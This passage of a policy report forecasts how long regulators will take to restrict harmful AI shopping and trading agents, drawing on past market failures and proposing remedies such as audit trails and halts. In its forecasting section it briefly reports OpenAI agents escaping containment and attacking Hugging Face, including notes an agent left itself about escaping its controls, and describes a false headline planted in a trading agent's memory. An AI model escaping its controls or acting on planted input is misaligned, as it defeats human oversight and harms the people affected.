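In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The investigation could reach shopping agents, but these reports do not mention them. The FTC's separate inquiry into personalized pricing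 concerns what sellers do with customers' data.

Regulators have recognized a danger from AI agents but not yet a harm, so none of this quite counts as recognition in the sense used for the older cases. The SEC's request for comments on high-frequency trading, four months before the 2010 crash, did not count either, because it documented no harm. If agents cause a crash in 2030, the recognition lag will still be measured from 2026, even though the Bank of England saw the possibility within weeks of Robinhood's launch.

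### What existing law already covers

For some harms, the binding rules predate AI agents. The Market Access Rule makes US brokers check every order, whether a person or an AI agent placed it, and the EU has similar controls on firms that trade by algorithm.

These controls suit an agent that goes wrong by itself, as Knight Capital's old code did in 2012. They are much less useful against herding. Each agent in Wang and Saxena's simulation started with about 300 shares, worth roughly $30,000. A broker would have no reason to stop a customer from selling shares she owned, but the damage came from 400 customers selling within four minutes.

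Contract law also already provides for agreements made by software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that almost every US state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. A customer generally can't escape a purchase just because software made it. In the Air Canada ruling, the tribunal applied a similar principle to a business when it rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

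Consumer law forbids unfair and deceptive practices whatever technology a company uses. If Meta told customers that Muse finds them the best deal but secretly chose deals based on fees, the FTC could probably act without a new statute. The FTC would first have to find out, though, and a customer who paid $6 too much would be unlikely to complain.

### The new AI laws and what they leave out

Three US states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, but none is mainly about markets. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers with over $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares the two laws. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes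 effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

These laws concern catastrophic risks. California's definition involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, for example through a cyberattack. Under the statute, a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage, so a stock-market crash set off by AI agents would not qualify, however much investors lost. Nor would an agent that steered ten million shoppers into paying $6 too much each, a total of $60 million.

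The EU's AI Act is broader, but how it applies to agents is disputed. Its definition of an AI system covers software with varying levels of autonomy, which includes agents, but the Act has no separate category for them. Its strictest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, which includes judging whether a person is creditworthy but not shopping or trading shares.

A general-purpose agent such as Muse or Dots could do any of these things. Under a strict reading of the Act, its provider must meet the high-risk requirements unless the provider rules out the listed uses. Under a looser reading, the requirements apply only when somebody offers the agent for such a use. Which reading is right will matter little until December 2027, when the first of those requirements are due to apply. Developers of the underlying general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the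 most demanding of these also concern large-scale risks.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent act. Its Treasury plans to consult on how to adapt payment rules to purchases by agents, according to Breeden. British regulators can supervise technology companies that the financial system depends on, once the Treasury designates them. In April 2026 it had designated none, and Meg Hillier, chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that these powers were "sitting unused".

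### Does current law suffice?

The best argument for leaving the law unchanged is that most of it regulates conduct. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a program carries it out, and somebody always owns the program. A statute written in 2026 might also suit only the agents of that year. The SEC may have had similar doubts about its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' predictive software, which it withdrew in June 2025. Foster and Sherman want the agency to take up those issues again.

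They also describe a gap in responsibility. Brokerages warn customers that they do not supervise or audit the outside agents that trade through them, while the AI companies that build the agents have mostly operated outside securities regulation. *睡着觉也能炒股？*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Robinhood says even the agents it hosts itself do not give investment advice, and compares using one to asking the internet or a friend. If Robinhood is right, a customer who loses money on an agent's bad idea may lack the protection she would have had with a human adviser.

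The second gap Hall identifies is that many financial crimes require proof of intent, and it is unclear what could replace intent if an agent commits an act that no person wanted. A program that taught itself to spoof would pose the same problem, and language models make it more pressing because small investors can now use them to trade.

Breeden does not think the existing frameworks can continue unchanged. She said they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it is unrealistic to expect a person to check everything an agent does. Many firms have not filled this gap with policies of their own. Aldridge and Krawciw examined 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI and found that only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it.

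Current law seems adequate when a single agent makes an obvious mistake, because a broker can block the order or a court can identify the company responsible. It is much weaker when thousands of agents each act reasonably but their combined actions cause harm. It is also weak when an agent's advice is slightly biased every time, because the law may forbid the bias but nobody is likely to notice it.

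## Forecasting oversight of AI agents from this record

The earlier cases can support a rough forecast of how long regulators will take to restrict harmful uses of AI agents. The usual method, reference-class forecasting, starts from how long similar cases took and adjusts for known differences.

### Why start from other cases

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) divides the method into three steps. The forecaster chooses a group of similar past cases, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new case within that distribution. The group has to be large enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough that the cases are comparable.

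Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once worked with a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. Then somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He admitted that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had all needed at least seven years. He had known this when he made his own guess, which was like everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

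The 40% who gave up matter as much to a forecast as the seven years, because they correspond to the open cases, such as flash orders in options, that may never get a rule.

Flyvbjerg concedes that the method can miss outcomes with no precedent, and that choosing a comparison group is harder when the technology is unfamiliar. Both problems apply to AI agents. A shopping agent ranks sellers, like the reservation screens that regulators took eight years to address. It also makes decisions for millions of separate customers who can't see how it works, much like the rent software that took them 20 years.

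### Two questions and how to settle them

Each question below has a starting date and a test, because people can argue for years about whether a vague forecast came true. The figures are this report's own calculations.

**How soon would a binding rule follow a sudden failure?** The period starts on the day AI agents' trades or purchases set off a market-wide halt, or force exchanges, brokers or payment companies to cancel at least $100 million of transactions. The event counts only if a public authority later names the agents as a main cause. The period ends when a new rule, court order or settlement restricting how agents trade or buy takes effect across the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU. A temporary rule counts, but guidance, voluntary promises and the opening of an inquiry do not.

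Two crashes are too few to forecast from, so the group below adds two other sudden trading failures that led to new rules.

| Event | First new rule | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Halts in single stocks | 5 weeks |
| Early market closure, October 1997 | Wider limits for market-wide halts | 6 months |
| Crash of October 1987 | First circuit breakers | 12 months |
| Knight Capital's error, August 2012 | Regulation SCI | 39 months |

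If the next failure is like these four, the time until a rule is equally likely to rank anywhere from fastest to slowest among the five. The chance of a rule is then one in five within five weeks, three in five within a year and four in five within 39 months.

With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on what counts. If temporary rules did not count, the 2010 response would have taken almost three years, and the chance of a rule within a year would drop from 60% to 40%. The group also leaves out scares that had no lasting consequences. *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) describes a 6% overnight fall in the British pound in 2016, which analysts blamed on algorithms, and a 60% jump in the shares of the taxi company Lyft after a typing error in its earnings report. Neither appears to have led to a new rule. Adding both would lower the 60% estimate to 43%. The test sets a high threshold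 partly to exclude events like these.

**How soon would a binding rule follow a gradual harm?** Such a harm could be a shopping agent steering customers towards sellers who pay its provider, or agents settling on higher prices. The period starts on 8 September 2026, when Meta opened Muse to customers, on the assumption that some hidden overcharge begins about then. It ends when a rule, order or settlement restricting the practice takes effect across one of the same three places, after a public authority has put the overcharge on record. The forecast applies only if agents do overcharge customers.

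The forecast starts from the survival estimate for the eight gradual harms. By that estimate, a quarter had a binding response within 5.5 years and half within 16, while almost a third still had none after 20.

### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

Officials are watching AI agents far more closely than anyone watched travel agents' terminals in 1976. By 23 July 2026, the White House was monitoring the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). Less than two weeks later, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes its agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Other AI companies then disclosed worrying events, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). By the end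 of September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened a formal investigation.

That is about ten weeks between the first official reaction and a federal inquiry, compared with 17 years for rent software. But a break-in, which has an obvious victim, is easier to notice than a shopper unknowingly paying $6 too much.

Existing law also covers much of what agents do. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that companies are responsible under consumer protection law for what their agents do, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Ferguson compared an agent to a tool, saying that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody asks what to do about the tool.

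Britain's regulators have taken a similar line. In October, four of them, working together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), set out how current law applies to personal AI agents in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). The Financial Conduct Authority has also clarified that a technology company may fall under financial regulation if its agents arrange loans, make payments or invest for customers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). In the United States, the chairman of the futures regulator, the CFTC, foresees rules for trading agents (PYMNTS's *CFTC’s Selig Sees Role for Compute Futures, Rules for AI Trading Agents* (2026)).

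Regulators, courts and prosecutors used powers they already had for all seven binding responses in the earlier cases, so none needed a new national statute.

The incident reports that the new state laws require should help with a sudden disaster, but not with a small overcharge.

Automated monitoring might catch overcharges that are too small to detect in a single purchase. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes that regulators run their own agents to collect anonymized data from many firms and look for signs of collusion or instability. Suppose a shopping agent overpays by $6 on average, but the gap between the price it pays and the best available price typically varies by $40 from one purchase to the next. One purchase would not reveal the overpayment, but 10,000 purchases would give the average gap to within about 80 cents, which is precise enough to detect it.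 No regulator appears to have such a system for shopping agents yet.

### Reasons to expect a longer lag

A reservation system did one job in one industry under one main regulator, whereas a personal agent might book a flight, take out a loan and buy shares. The British statement involved four regulators, covering competition, finance, personal data and communications. If an agent costs its users $20 million a year and the loss is spread evenly over four regulators' fields, each may see a $5 million problem and put more urgent work first.

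Industry sets some of the rules for AI agents. According to International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026), an industry body with 40 members governs the standard that agents use to spend money, while the US government had issued no rules of its own by late August. An industry body can often move faster than a government, but its members may have no interest in stopping misuse, as was the case with the airlines that jointly owned the fare database.

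Rules for a technology with so many uses are also hard to write. According to Frazier, more than a dozen members of Congress complained that the SEC's 2023 proposal on predictive software, which the agency later withdrew, was vague enough to cover spreadsheets.

Poor data may be the biggest obstacle. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), oversight of trading software assumes that the software's logic is written down, that the firm's accounts show the software's current state, and that the same inputs produce the same decision. Agents based on language models break all three assumptions. They can store a belief in memory for days and may decide differently when given identical information twice.

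In their invented example, a false headline reaches a trading agent on day 1, and the agent stores the belief that a company's outlook is good. Acting on that belief, it buys shares twice in the following days, and by day 9 it has lost money. An order audit trail would show investigators both purchases, but not the headline that caused them. Asking the agent for its reasons is not much use, because its explanation may not match how it reached the decision. Tracing a fault is even harder when several agents work together. On one benchmark of failed runs, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2%.

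Ren and colleagues surveyed the research on trading agents and found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. American guidance issued in April 2026 on how firms should check their models does not cover agents.

Political resistance could delay oversight by years. In March 2026 President Trump asked Congress for a federal framework that would override state AI laws, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass that year. If a framework did pass, it might override state laws before comparable federal rules took effect.

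Ferguson says this is not the time for new laws. In 2025 his agency also cancelled its own order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. So even if a law covers AI agents, oversight also depends on whether the regulator is willing to enforce it.

### The adjusted forecasts

For a sudden failure on a stock exchange, the reasons to expect faster or slower regulation roughly cancel out. Regulators would have trouble establishing why the AI agents acted as they did, but in 2010 they didn't need such an explanation to introduce the first trading halts. The forecast therefore stays at a 60% chance of a binding rule within a year and an 80% chance within 39 months.

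A failure among shopping or payment agents would probably take longer to produce a rule. It would attract as much publicity as a crash, but, as with the gradual harms, no exchange could halt the activity or adopt a rule for everyone. Of the seven gradual harms that authorities have recognized, only the poster case got a binding response within a year of recognition. Halfway between that one in seven and the 60% is about 37%.

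The Hugging Face attack does not meet the test, because it involved no trades or purchases, but it is a useful check. More than four months after the White House first reacted, the attack had led to investigations, a Senate hearing and voluntary commitments, but apparently no binding rule on agents. By comparison, regulators approved the first new trading halts five weeks after the 2010 flash crash.

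For gradual harm, most of the reasons to expect a faster response affect how soon regulators notice, while the reasons to expect a slower one mostly affect how long an agency then takes to gather evidence and win a case. If close attention halved the typical recognition lag from six years to three and the response lag stayed the same, the total would fall by three years.

| Share of cases with a binding response | All eight gradual harms | Without flash orders and the race for speed | After taking off three years |
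|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 5.5 years | 5.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Half | 16 years | 8 years | 5 to 13 years |
| Three quarters | Over 20 years | 16 years | 13 to over 17 years |

The third column is there because regulators may have reasonably decided to leave those two practices alone. The midpoints of the ranges give a 25% chance of a binding response by spring 2029, 50% by autumn 2035, and 75% by autumn 2041.

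The three-year reduction is a judgement. If attention moves elsewhere and recognition takes as long as it used to, the even-odds date falls between 2034 and 2042.

### Are older systems a fair guide?

One objection to forecasting from these lags is that they come from narrow software that rarely changed. Kurshan and colleagues argue that current controls assume fixed, well-specified algorithms that a firm validates once, whereas agents may keep learning and can behave in ways nobody planned. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) makes a similar point and adds that regulators expect to trace a decision to a particular person. With agents, several programs may each do only part of the work behind a decision.

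The objection applies to the reservation screens of 1976 but not to Google's display advertising. Google launched at least five major changes to its auctions between 2013 and 2019, and could adjust them continually in between. That case took 16 years, twice as long as the case of the screens. One fast-changing system can't settle the question, but it suggests that rapid change makes the lag longer, so the objection is no reason for optimism.

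If a company replaces the model behind its agent every six months, it would go through eight models in four years, the estimated median response lag for gradual harms. It would go through 40 in the 20 years that rent software went without a binding federal response. Investigators would collect their evidence from one model, and the order would apply to another that might work quite differently. In a similar case, a federal judge in 2025 condemned Google's "last look" advantage, which Google had given up in 2019.

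But this way of counting exaggerates the problem when the harm comes from the owner's incentives. A provider that earns fees from sellers has the same reason to steer customers whichever model it uses, just as United had much the same reason to favour its own flights in 1998 as in 1976. A rule that stops fees from influencing an agent's choice would still work after 40 changes of model, while a rule that prohibits a particular technique might be obsolete after one.

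The analogy is weakest for sudden failures. Every event in that group took place in securities markets, where officials could see prices and exchanges could stop trading. Those cases would be a poor guide if millions of agents moved their owners' savings out of the same bank one evening.

### Remedies borrowed from finance

Several proposals would apply financial safeguards to agents. They work on different parts of the lag, and some prevent harm without shortening either part.

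A halt that is already in place needs no new rule, so it can reduce the damage done during the response lag. In Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, a simple rule outside the language model froze the agents' orders and prevented most of the fall. But a halt needs a sudden, visible disruption to trigger it, so it would miss harms such as a million shoppers each paying slightly too much.

Albert Kyle, who studied crashes for the Brady commission, proposes slowing orders down. Traders would state how many shares they want to trade and the maximum speed at which they will trade, and the exchange would fill the order gradually, Frazier explains. Suppose 400 agents each decide to sell 300 shares after the same false headline. If they sell at once, 120,000 shares reach the market within minutes. If the sales are spread evenly over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, only about 1,200 shares are sold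 in the first four minutes, and people have time to discover that the headline is false. But investors with a good reason to sell quickly would also have to wait.

The economist Tyler Cowen expects such herding to fade as companies develop a wider variety of models. He may be right in the long run, but he accepts that relying on just a few models could cause trouble.

**Audit trails.** Better records could shorten both lags for gradual harm, because regulators need them to notice an overcharge and to prove it. For trading agents, Ren and colleagues want records of what the agent read, what it remembered, which model was running and who approved the order, kept where the agent cannot change them. A shopping agent's record would also need the offers it rejected and the fee attached to each. Stock-market regulators waited 32 years for brokers to begin reporting to their audit trail, so it would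 be sensible to settle the format of these records before there are a billion agents.

A regulator may not need to see everyone's records. Frazier describes a proposal by Andrew Lo, an economist at MIT, under which financial institutions would encrypt their trading plans so that a regulator could see the overall pattern but not who planned what. In one simple technique of this kind, three brokers hold orders to sell 50, 20 and 30 shares. Each splits its number into three random parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two. Each adds up the three parts it holds and reports only the sum. The three sums add up to 100, but nobody learns another broker's figure. A regulator could use such totals to spot herding before a crash.

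Reports of near misses would help in a similar way. Wang and Saxena point out that aviation collects them, but that there are no agreed standard categories for recording which part of an AI agent failed. Without those categories, many reports of the same fault could look like unrelated accidents.

**Checks before launch** could remove the lag, since the restrictions would be in force before anyone was harmed. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that trading firms already have to set limits on orders, install kill switches, watch for manipulation and keep full records. According to Wang and Saxena, the academic trading agents they examined lack controls that are already mandatory for algorithmic trading, and nobody has worked out how those duties apply to an agent's parts.

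In *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, Azzutti would go further and extend the EU AI Act's approach to trading. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as training data, documentation and human oversight, are more detailed than the equivalent part of MiFID II.

But a regulator can only test for a harm it has thought of, which is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. A vendor may also update the model after the test, so that customers are no longer using the approved version. An agent that passes every test alone may still help cause a crash when 400 copies run together.

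Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that agents operate like fiduciaries, who must put a client's interests first (CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). Financial advisers often have such a duty already. A fiduciary duty would do little to help an agency discover steering, but it would shorten the response lag, because the agency would have to show only that the agent had put the provider's interests ahead of the customer's, not that the provider had deceived anyone.

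| Remedy | Recognition lag | Response lag | Most useful against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | No effect | Limits the damage meanwhile | Sudden harm |
| Slower orders | No effect | Limits the damage meanwhile | Sudden harm |
| Audit trails | Shorter | Shorter | Gradual harm |
| Checks before launch | None, if the check works | None, if the check works | Faults in a single agent |
| Duty to the customer | Little effect | Shorter | Steering |

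If a government could adopt only one of these measures for shopping agents, it should probably choose the audit trail, because the longest delays in the record came from harms regulators could not see.

### What other forecasters expect

Published forecasts cover different events, so their odds are not directly comparable. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the forecast closest to oversight of AI agents, from a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034.

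That is faster than the forecast for gradual harm, which reaches even odds about five years later. One reason is that a government can block a release because of what might happen, before anyone proves a loss. The forecasters who expected early action pointed to new EU powers that took effect in August 2026. Those who expected later action argued that governments usually regulate how people use a technology, not its release. The market cases support the second argument, since every binding response restricted software already in use.

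On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, but it shows how fast a government can act when it treats AI as an export control issue.

The survey also suggests when a sudden failure might come. The median expert saw a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035. Most respondents had infrastructure failures and cyberattacks in mind, not markets. So it could take much longer for a failure to happen than for regulators to make a rule afterwards.

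Forecasters have given new legislation much lower odds, and so far they have been right. The crowd's final estimate on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* was a 1% chance that a federal law substantively regulating AI would pass before 2026, and none did. The forecast on a similar Metaculus question, *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*, was 5%, though only four people had contributed.

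The RAND question excluded executive orders and agency rules made under existing law, so none of the seven binding responses in the market cases would have counted. A forecaster could therefore expect both no AI statute from Congress and a binding rule within a year of a crash.

Forecasters at a 2023 workshop put the chance of US limits on computing power for training AI by 2025 at 10%, or 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, according to Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*. Only five or six people answered each question on average. The market record suggests that disasters have a larger effect than that, since three of the four sudden failures led to a new rule within a year, but only one of the eight gradual harms had a binding response within a year and a half of deployment. However, a five-minute trading halt is a much smaller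 demand on an industry than a limit on computing power.
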